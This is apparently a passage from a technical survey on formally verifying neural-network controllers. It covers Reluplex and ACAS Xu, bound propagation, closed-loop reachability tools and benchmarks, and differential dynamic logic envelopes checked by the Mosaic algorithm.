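This search never had to consider the on and off cases of a neuron separately. On harder queries, repairing one pair can repeatedly break another. After five repairs of the same pair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0. In each case the ReLU becomes a linear equation. The property holds if every case ends without a solution.

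Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some queries may need a huge number of splits. Two techniques kept the number down on the ACAS Xu networks. The first derives tighter bounds on variables during the search. If the lower bound of a neuron's input rises above zero, the neuron must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others this way. The second traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, Reluplex undoes the later three at once.

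### Ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions. With a four-hour limit per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

They then ran the ten properties. The times below are totals over all networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

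| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: intruder distant and much slower, COC score at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| φ₂: same situation, COC never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching, no COC | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| φ₄: intruder ahead, slower and flying away, no COC | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
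| φ₅: intruder near and approaching from the left, strong right | 1 | proof | 5.4 |
| φ₆: intruder far enough away, COC | 1 | proof | 50.1 |
| φ₇: large vertical separation, no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after weak left, COC or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| φ₉: intruder nearby after weak right, strong left | 1 | proof | 27.7 |
| φ₁₀: intruder far away, COC | 1 | proof | 5.5 |

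The completed queries took just over ten days in total. For φ₃, Reluplex made 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network, although each network's 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns.

The counterexamples to φ₂ exposed a fault in the assertion. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give COC the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The counterexample to φ₈ revealed a real defect in the network, whose output disagreed with the lookup table at that point. The defect was to be corrected by retraining.

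Reluplex also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points of one network. At one point, it found that changing each input variable by at most 0.05 could change the advisory, and it proved that changes of at most 0.025 could not. The slowest of these checks took about four hours.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could invalidate their proofs. The algorithm is sound in exact arithmetic, but the implementation used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. These checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee that they are correct.

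### Bound propagation on two neurons

Many later verifiers start from guaranteed bounds instead of trial values. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 3

and the claim that y is at most 1. The claim is true, because y is the function clip(x) from the Turing-machine construction, which never leaves the range from 0 to 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's input lies in [−2, 3], so its output lies in [0, 3]. The second neuron's input lies in [−3, 2], so its output lies in [0, 2]. This gives an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3 on the difference, which does not prove the claim. The bound combines the largest first output, which occurs at x = 3, with the smallest second output, which occurs only for x ≤ 1.

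Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of ReLU(z) bends at zero, so it lies below the straight line through its two end points and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

An upper bound on y needs an upper line for the first neuron and, because of the minus sign, a lower line for the second:

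y ≤ 0.6x + 1.2 − α(x − 1) = (0.6 − α)x + 1.2 + α

With α = 0 this bound reaches 3 at x = 3, and with α = 1 it reaches 3 at x = −2, so neither choice improves on the intervals. The best choice is α = 0.6, for which x cancels out and the bound is 1.8 everywhere, still above 1.

Branch and bound now splits the question on the second neuron, which switches at x = 1:

- If x lies in [−2, 1], the second neuron outputs 0. The upper line for the first neuron is now (x + 2)/3, which is at most 1.
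- If x lies in [1, 3], both neurons are on, and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Both cases give an upper bound of 1, so the claim holds. The split removed one bend and also narrowed the range of inputs, which tightened the line for the other neuron. Halving the input interval at x = 0.5 would also have worked.

### From two neurons to 300

The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same steps to large networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its core as linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. To bound an output from above, it can work backwards through the layers. Wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes the upper line, and wherever the coefficient is negative, the lower line. At the input layer this leaves a single linear function a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. Its largest value over a box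 with lower ends ℓᵢ and upper ends uᵢ is easy to compute:

b + Σ (max(aᵢ, 0) · uᵢ + min(aᵢ, 0) · ℓᵢ)

The α in the tool's name refers to the adjustable slopes, which the tool improves using gradients. If a bound is too loose, the tool splits the problem and recalculates the bound for each part. The β refers to a method that includes the conditions from earlier splits in the bound propagation. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, while simplex-based solvers make little use of such hardware.

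For φ₃, it is enough to show on each part of the box that one of the four other scores stays below the COC score, and that score can differ between parts. Splitting the box is practical because it has only five dimensions. For an image network with thousands of inputs, it would produce far too many parts, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, which represents the on and off states of neurons by whole-number variables (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

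### The benchmark in 2026

ACAS Xu is still part of the annual neural network verification competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 186 instances, covering properties φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, so a complete run takes at most six hours. In 2017 Reluplex needed an average of 11 minutes per network for φ₃, one of its easier properties, and more than two days for φ₆.

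All thirteen tools in the 2026 ranking entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. α,β-CROWN ranked first overall, as it had in 2025, but the ranking combines results on 30 benchmarks and does not measure performance on ACAS Xu alone. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, ranked second. Its methods include linear bounds with adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

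Some tools give weaker assurance than others. SobolBox, for instance, samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs near the samples. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, but its developers call these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Any counterexample it finds is easy to check by running the network.

Ladner and colleagues also include a benchmark of existing problems made harder, some of which use ACAS Xu networks. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose bounds do not determine whether they are on or off. Two networks that behave alike can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, depending on how their weights represent the function. This matters to an engineer who is free to retrain a controller.

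### Why these properties do not keep aircraft apart

None of the ten properties describes how the aircraft move. The box of φ₃ shows how much this leaves out. In it, two aircraft at the same altitude start at most 1,800 ft apart and close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they pass in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 ft to the side. Even from the most favourable corner of the box, the aircraft pass within 200 ft of each other. Aviation analysts count a horizontal distance below 500 ft, with no vertical separation, as a near mid-air collision.

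A network can thus satisfy φ₃ in every state of the box yet prevent a near mid-air collision in none of them. The proof does rule out an inconsistent gap in the region where the network should alert. Whether the alert came early enough depends on the advisories at larger distances and on how the aircraft responded to them. Katz and colleagues left to future work a proof that following the advisories prevents collisions.

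### Unsafe encounters in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship receives a new advisory every second and follows it exactly and immediately, and the sensors are perfect. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart and counts as unsafe if they are in a near mid-air collision at any of the checks made every second.

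Their method rounds the state of the two aircraft to a grid before the network reads it. A verifier then needs to run the network only at grid points and can ignore its layers and weights. The search goes backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all unsafe states into small sets, each with a possible last advisory.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. For a fixed advisory the equations of motion are linear, so they can run backwards.
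3. Keep only those earlier states at which the networks really give that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which reveals an unsafe encounter.

With a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the unsafe states formed 1,267,200 sets. The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. Rounding could have caused these encounters, so Bak and Tran replayed them from the same starting states with the original networks and no rounding. The replays also ended in near mid-air collisions.

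In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. A longer range might fix this. Another encounter is more troubling, because the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle θ jumps from −π to π, although the intruder's direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

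The system with rounding has been proved safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For the proof to apply in flight, engineers would have to build the rounding into the controller, which would then behave like a large lookup table again. The original networks have an unsafe encounter at 964.1 ft/s, just below the proven range.

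Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, and an average of 17 per batch were unsafe. For aircraft whose vertical separation shrinks during the encounter, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. In those simulations the ownship never flew faster than 343 ft/s in an unsafe encounter, far below the 964.1 ft/s the backward search found.

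The counterexamples refute the claim that the prototype always keeps aircraft apart under ideal conditions, but they don't show that it makes flying more dangerous overall. Designers of such systems usually estimate the risk of collision with and without the system, and a system can reduce the overall risk even if it causes a few collisions. An earlier simulation study, which Bak and Tran cite, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision with these networks at about 10⁻⁴ when sensing and control were imperfect.

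### Guaranteed bounds on a probability

A yes-or-no analysis marks a system as unsafe even if the unsafe encounters are extremely unlikely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. (The first author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

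The method divides the input space into cells. For each cell c, a network verifier determines the set A(c) of actions that the network might choose somewhere in the cell. The plant model supplies a finite number of outcomes for each action, with probabilities pᵢ. An outcome can lead from one cell into several others, which form the set Cᵢ. The bound P(c) is 1 for every cell that overlaps the unsafe states, and for all others it satisfies

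P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′))

Both maxima assume the worst case, so the result can overestimate the risk but not underestimate it. Katz and colleagues use the example of an agent on slippery ground that must avoid a pit. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose the worst neighbouring cells have bounds of 0.5 above, 0.1 to the right, 0.2 to the left and 0 below. Going up then has a bound of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.38, and going right has a bound of 0.14. If the verifier cannot exclude either action, the cell's bound is 0.38, even if the network chooses up in only a small corner of the cell.

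Small cells reduce this overestimate but require more calls to the verifier. The algorithm therefore starts with one cell for the whole input space and splits a cell only if the network might choose more than one action in it. Before each call, it can run the network at the cell's corners, and if the actions there differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier.

The bound depends on the outcome probabilities in the plant model, so the true risk may exceed it if real intruders turn more often than modeled. Katz and colleagues applied the method to collision-avoidance networks that they describe as only "loosely inspired by" ACAS X. Their guarantees therefore do not apply to the 45 networks in which Bak and Tran found unsafe encounters.

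## Safety over a fixed number of steps in benchmark control systems

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a set of starting states, computing step by step which states the system can reach. The developer supplies a starting set I, a goal set G, an unsafe set A and a horizon of T steps. Bak and Tran instead searched backwards from a collision.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems. A front car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s brakes when it is 79 to 100 m ahead of a rear car travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 s. The problem has no goal set, that is, no set of states that the system must reach.

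The exact set of states that the loop can reach after t steps rarely has a usable description. A tool therefore computes an enclosure Eₜ, a simpler set that contains it. With next(E) for all states that the closed loop can reach from E in one step, the enclosures must satisfy:

1. I ⊆ E₀
2. next(Eₜ) ⊆ Eₜ₊₁ for every t < T
3. Eₜ ∩ A = ∅ for every t ≤ T
4. Eₖ ⊆ G for some k ≤ T

Each enclosure is an assertion about one step, and the tool finds all of them automatically. The user does not have to invent an invariant, and mostly writes the numerical bounds of a few boxes.

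The method is sound but incomplete. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches, and the tool must return "inconclusive". Condition 4 is also stricter than the reach-avoid property, because it requires all trajectories to be in the goal set at the same step. Most of the benchmarks contain sines, cosines or sigmoid networks, so they fall outside the classes known to be decidable.

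### Why enclosures grow

Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and the controller outputs u = −0.5x. Then x′ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. From the starting set [−1, 1], it is within 1/1024 of zero after ten steps.

Interval arithmetic first computes the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], and then adds it to the range of x, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. This calculation ignores the dependence of u on x, so the result allows for x = 1 and u = 0.5, a combination the controller never produces. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5 again, and after ten steps the enclosure reaches 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 in both directions.

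Boxes also discard relationships between coordinates. If a plant rotates the square [−1, 1]² by 45 degrees per step, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide, although the true set never changes size.

Splitting the starting set [−1, 1] into 100 equal intervals lowers the ten-step bound in the first example from 58 to about 0.6. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so 100 intervals for each of six variables make 10¹² boxes. Everett describes an algorithm that reduces the computation needed to bound a network's outputs. It uses random samples to find outputs that certainly occur, and stops splitting a piece once the piece's enclosure lies within the range of those outputs.

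### Keeping variables connected

An enclosure can preserve the connection between the state x and the control input u by writing all quantities in terms of the same symbols. Let x = s, where s lies between −1 and 1. Then u = −0.5s and the next state is x′ = 0.5s, which is exact.

A zonotope is a set in several dimensions, described by a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own symbol between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope rotates its vectors, so the result is exact. The star sets in NNV add linear inequalities on the symbols, so NNV can split a set exactly in two at a ReLU. Polynomial zonotopes, which the tool CORA uses, also allow products of symbols. For example, the pair (s, s²) describes a piece of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose.

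A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. For example, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error of at most 0.00026 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Verisig let tools for differential equations analyze sigmoid networks by treating σ(tx) as a quantity g that evolves from t = 0 to t = 1 at the rate x · g(1 − g). Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor models. *POLAR* (2021) passes Taylor models through both the plant and the network, and reports faster computation and tighter enclosures than Verisig 2.0, ReachNN* and NNV on a suite of benchmarks.

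Real networks are not linear, so some error enters at every step. Suppose a verifier can show only that u lies within 0.01 of −0.5x. If it tracks how u depends on x, the radius r of the enclosure becomes 0.5r + 0.01 at each step. It settles near 0.02 because the closed loop halves the radius before each new error is added.

### One graph for plant and network

Polynomial methods from control theory take a lot of computation for large networks. Encoding the whole loop as a mixed-integer program also scales badly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead takes the linear bound propagation and branch and bound used in open-loop verifiers and extends them to the plant.

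Their interface, RAIL, represents each nonlinear function in the dynamics by a node with a linear lower and a linear upper bound, as if it were a neuron. It obtains the bounds from values on a grid. Take x² between −1 and 1, with grid points −1, 0 and 1. The lower values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75 and the upper values 1, 0 and 1, joined by straight lines, enclose x² everywhere. RAIL needs a single line on each side, so for a chosen slope it moves the lower line up until it touches a lower grid value, and the upper line down in the same way. With slope 0 this gives

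−0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1

If the tool splits the interval at 0, slope 1 gives a much tighter result on the right half:

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x

Every slope gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust slopes with gradients, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

The full graph has one copy of the controller and of the dynamics for each time step, linked by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + B u(xₜ) + εₜ)

Here δ is the length of a step, F is the plant's own rate of change, B is the matrix that multiplies the action u, and εₜ is a bounded disturbance. Bound propagation through the graph bounds the state at any step by linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances. In the example x′ = x − 0.5x, it would give the exact factor 1/1024 over ten steps.

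CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound algorithm on this graph, can split a problem by fixing whether a neuron is on or off, or by cutting the range of a state variable at any time step. For example, a cut at step 15 can separate trajectories by their speed at that step. Every trajectory belongs to at least one of the parts, so the property holds if it holds for each part. To choose a split, CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which one would tighten the bound most.

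By default, the tool encloses the state in a box at each step, which takes little computation but discards the relations between the state variables. It propagates linear bounds across several steps only where the boxes fail to prove the property.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on the benchmarks. In one controller with 500 neurons, only 7 could switch in the initial pass, so most of the imprecision came from the plant. With 96 parts in both cases, cutting the state at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% more time.

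### Twelve test problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from nine ARCH-COMP systems, on one workstation with a consumer graphics card. The systems include:

- TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to steady
- the unicycle, a simple model of a car
- navigation, in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle

The table gives times in seconds. A question mark means an inconclusive result or an error, and a dash means the tool does not support the problem. An asterisk means the specification fails, in which case the time is how long the tool took to compute the enclosures.

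| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | ? | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | ? | 562 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | ? | ? | 3,941 |
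| Single pendulum* | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 20 | 14.6 | ? | 61.1 | ? | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 3.5 | ? | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | ? | ? | ? | ? | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | ? | ? | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | ? | ? | – |

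CLIPPER settled ten problems, CORA eight and immrax seven. OVERTVerify, a second mixed-integer tool, settled the same four as OvertPoly and took four and a half hours on the unicycle. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on navigation, where the set of states rotates with the vehicle's heading. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which fit a rotated set poorly, so it needs more splits.

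These results apply to simplified versions of the ARCH-COMP systems. The original systems run in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced the differential equations with Euler steps, which hold the rate of change constant during each step. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code for the comparison. In the 2026 competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 11 of the same 12 problems in their original continuous-time form. CLIPPER's lead therefore holds only for discrete-time analysis.

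Euler steps can change the correct answer. Apart from a small push from the rotating weight, the cart in TORA obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, so the size of its swing stays constant. An Euler step of length δ multiplies x₁² + x₂² by 1 + δ², so ten steps of half a second more than triple the distance from rest. This probably explains why TORA 2 and 3 miss their goal in the table, even though four tools prove that they reach it in continuous time.

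The published settings for TORA 1 cannot be right. They give a one-second step and a starting set with x₁ at least 0.6 and x₂ at most −0.6. With these settings, the Euler rule takes x₁ below −2.3 at the third step, whatever the controller does. Yet five tools certified that x₁ stays between −2 and 2 for all 20 steps. The experiments may have used a smaller step than the paper states.

### The 2026 competition

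Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV and Verisig entered in earlier years. The table summarises the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for 11 of the 12 benchmarks and gives the fastest and slowest times among the tools that reached the stated result.

| Benchmark | Result | Tools | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
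| Cruise control | proved | 4 | 0.1–3.2 |
| TORA, stay within limits | proved | 3 | 2.9–66 |
| TORA, reach goal (two controllers) | proved | 4 | 0.04–7.1 |
| Unicycle | proved | 3 | 7.1–10.5 |
| Single pendulum | proved | 3 | 0.6–4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | proved | 2 | 67–825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | refuted | 3 | 0.4–5.6 |
| Airplane | refuted | 3 | 1.9–6.8 |
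| Attitude control | proved | 3 | 3.2–7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved | 2 | 33–3,466 |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved | 2 | 135–412 |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved | 4 | 2.3–33 |
| Spacecraft docking | open | 0 | – |
| Cart-pole | open | 0 | – |

The twelfth benchmark is a vertical collision-avoidance system that issues an advisory every second for ten seconds. Its specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools checked only one at each step. If the pilot always picks the middle value, three tools prove the system safe for two of the four starting climb rates and unsafe for the other two. If the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closest, two tools prove it safe for only one climb rate.

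Immrax models the controller as updating its action continuously, but the benchmark controllers hold each action until the next control step. Because of this difference, immrax finds a violation for the single pendulum, while the other three tools prove the specification. For attitude control, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but the text describes the benchmark as verified.

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Open-loop verifiers handle much larger networks, so size alone does not explain the failures. In the docking benchmark, the controller has 512 neurons and the spacecraft's equations of motion are linear. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance from the other spacecraft and is the only nonlinear constraint in the competition. For the cart-pole, which has to balance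 a pole on a moving cart, they suspect the control rate. The controller acts every 0.02 s and the specification extends to 10 s, or 500 steps.

Some tools succeeded only on smaller starting sets. CORA proved the cart-pole property after shrinking the set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for a set with 1% of the original width in each of six dimensions, which leaves one trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach covered the full set by splitting it into 1,024 parts, which took almost an hour.

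Training can make a controller's safety easier to prove. The robust navigation controller was trained on sets of perturbed states instead of single states. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds but took 412 seconds for the standard controller, which has the same architecture.

The 2026 results are essentially the same as those of 2025. The main change was in speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's libraries cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

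### What a proof over five seconds covers

A bounded proof covers every state in the starting set and every disturbance within the stated limits. Such a proof is enough for a manoeuvre with a definite end. The navigation proof, for example, shows that the robot passes the obstacle and is in the goal region after 6 seconds. If a second controller is proved safe from every state in which the first may hand over, the two proofs cover the whole trip.

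The cruise-control proof has no such end point. By the benchmark's equations, the front car is still moving at about 23 m/s after the 5 seconds and needs more than ten more seconds to stop. The proof does not exclude a collision in that time, and it does not cover a front car that brakes harder or a starting gap of 60 m. If an analysis uses discrete time, its proof covers only the sampling instants, so a robot could clip the corner of an obstacle between two of them.

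Extending the horizon is not practical for systems that run for hours. At ten control steps per second, one hour has 36,000 steps. If the enclosure widens by 0.1% per step, it is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as wide after an hour.

Engineers can instead repeat a short analysis while the system runs, starting each time from the latest measurements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how developers use this online reachability analysis to account for uncertainty about the surroundings of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Each proof covers only a short period, so it helps only if the vehicle has a safe fallback in case the next proof fails.

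A bounded analysis can also prove safety for unlimited time. If the enclosure after some step k lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies again from there, and the union of the enclosures up to step k is an inductive invariant. For x′ = x − 0.5x, one step is enough because the enclosure [−0.5, 0.5] lies inside the starting set [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic does not give this proof because its enclosure after one step is [−1.5, 1.5].

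## Unlimited-time safety of a vertical collision-avoidance network

VCAS, the vertical system related to ACAS Xu, uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues analysed these networks with a method called VerSAILLE, which does not follow the aircraft forwards in time. People first prove that a control envelope is safe for unlimited time. A program then derives a condition on single actions from the envelope, and a verifier checks whether the network's actions meet that condition.

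### Differential dynamic logic

The envelope proof uses differential dynamic logic, dL for short. Its formulas describe hybrid programs, which combine ordinary program steps with motion along differential equations. Hybrid programs consist of a few constructs:

- x := e sets x to the value of e, and x := * sets x to an arbitrary real number
- ?Q continues only if Q holds
- {ẋ = f(x) & Q} lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q holds
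- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α* repeats α any number of times

The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of α, so Hoare's triple {P} C {Q} becomes P → [C]Q. For the two cars, with gap d, closing speed c and acceleration a, safety takes the form

Init → [(ctrl; t := 0; {ḋ = −c, ċ = a, ṫ = 1 & t ≤ T})*] d > 0

Here ctrl is the envelope, which chooses a, and the clock t makes the controller act at least every T seconds. The motion may stop at any moment before then, so "after every run" includes every moment between control actions. The loop can repeat any number of times, so the formula covers trips of any length.

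Users prove such formulas in the theorem prover KeYmaera X by supplying the loop invariant and guiding the proof with commands called tactics. A small kernel checks every inference, so a bug in the rest of the software cannot turn a false formula into a theorem.

### The invariant for car following

Suppose that the rear car closes on the front car at 20 m/s and can brake at B = 5 m/s². Full braking reduces the closing speed to zero in 4 s. The average closing speed during that time is 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 40 m. In general it shrinks by c²/(2B), which gives the invariant

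d > 0 and (c ≤ 0 or d > c²/(2B))

Teuber and colleagues print their version with "≥", but the inequality must be strict, because full braking from a gap of exactly 40 m ends with a gap of zero, which violates d > 0.

The difference d − c²/(2B) is the distance the car has in reserve. If the controller holds the acceleration a for T seconds, the equations for the next gap and closing speed give

new reserve = reserve − (1 + a/B)(cT + aT²/2)

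With full braking (a = −B), the first factor is zero and the reserve stays the same, so the envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other action only if the new reserve is positive.

Take a gap of 42 m, a closing speed of 20 m/s and T = 0.1 s. The reserve is 2 m.

- If the network outputs −2 m/s², the step uses up 0.6 × 1.99 ≈ 1.19 m. The new reserve is 0.81 m, so the output is acceptable.
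- If the network outputs +1 m/s², the step uses up 1.2 × 2.005 ≈ 2.41 m. The new reserve is −0.41 m, so the output is unacceptable.

After the second output, the car will hit the front car at about 2 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. The gap is still almost 40 m at that point, so a test that checks only for crashes would not yet detect a problem.

Shorter intervals use less of the reserve, so the check for the full T seconds also covers a controller that acts early. The full envelope also has a clause for when the closing speed reaches zero during the interval, because the gap is smallest at that moment rather than at the end.

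### From the envelope to a check on the network

As a hybrid program, the simplified envelope is

a := −B ∪ (a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A and new reserve > 0))

where A is the maximum acceleration. This program describes many possible controllers, while a network is one particular controller with thousands of weights, which KeYmaera X is not built to handle. A procedure called ModelPlex connects the two. It transforms the envelope, by proven steps, into a formula of real arithmetic, the monitor M(s, a). Whenever M(s, a) holds, the envelope has a run that chooses action a in state s. For the cars, the monitor says that a is −B, or that a lies between −B and A and leaves a positive reserve.

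The verifier then has to check one statement about the network f:

for all states s: I(s) → M(s, f(s))

The statement involves neither the plant nor time, but it gives safety for unlimited time by induction. The starting state satisfies the invariant I. If the state after k steps satisfies I, the check guarantees that the network's action satisfies the monitor, so the envelope allows that action. The dL proof shows that after any action the envelope allows, the system stays safe until the next control step and satisfies I again.

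Teuber and colleagues also represent the network as a hybrid program so that the conclusion is a theorem of dL. This program, called a "nondeterministic mirror", picks arbitrary outputs and continues only if they equal the network's.

A network is reliable only within the range of inputs it was trained on, so VerSAILLE lets the user add bounds on the variables. In the formal model, a test after each plant step discards runs that leave these bounds. For the cruise controller, the gap between the cars had to lie between 0 and 100. The guarantee therefore covers a trip of any length but does not apply if the gap exceeds 100.

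### How Mosaic handles the polynomials

The check searches for a counterexample, a state that satisfies I and for which the network's action violates M. Existing network verifiers require an input set with flat sides, such as a box, and a list of unsafe output sets that also have flat sides. The cruise-control query does not fit this form because it contains products such as c² and ac and nests "and" and "or" freely. The algorithm Mosaic translates it into queries that these verifiers accept.

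Mosaic first encloses each polynomial constraint between linear ones. With B = 5, the curve c²/10 lies below the line 2c and above the line 2c − 10 for closing speeds from 0 to 20. Therefore

d > 2c ⇒ d > c²/10 ⇒ d > 2c − 10

At c = 10, the upper line is 10 m above the curve. Splitting the range there and using the lines c and 3c − 20 reduces the largest distance to 2.5 m. Mosaic adds the linear constraints to the query and keeps the polynomial ones for later.

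It then divides the input space into tiles on which each linear input constraint is either true everywhere or false everywhere, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each tile. If seven unsafe combinations of inputs and outputs are spread over three input regions, a direct translation would send the verifier seven queries and compute the network's outputs for the same regions several times. Mosaic sends three queries, on tiles that never overlap.

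The verifier, nnenum, works only with the linear constraints, so some of its counterexamples are spurious. For instance, it might report an unsafe action for gaps between 0.5 and 2 m and closing speeds between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s. These states satisfy d > 2c − 10, but none satisfies the invariant, because c²/10 is at least 2.3 m at those speeds.

An exact check removes such cases. On a region where no neuron switches between active and inactive, the algorithm can replace the ReLU network with one linear formula. It substitutes this formula into the original polynomial constraints and passes those constraints to an SMT solver. Their only variables are the network's inputs (two for the cruise controller), however many neurons the network has. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the number of inputs, but only singly exponential in the number of neurons.

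Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks and bounded variables. NCubeV, their implementation for ReLU networks, can also list every region that contains a counterexample.

For one of the VCAS networks, a direct translation could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of constraints. Mosaic checks early whether a combination is arithmetically possible, and only 66,700 combinations passed this test. Grouping them by tile reduced the number of queries to about 19,000.

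### Results for the two cars

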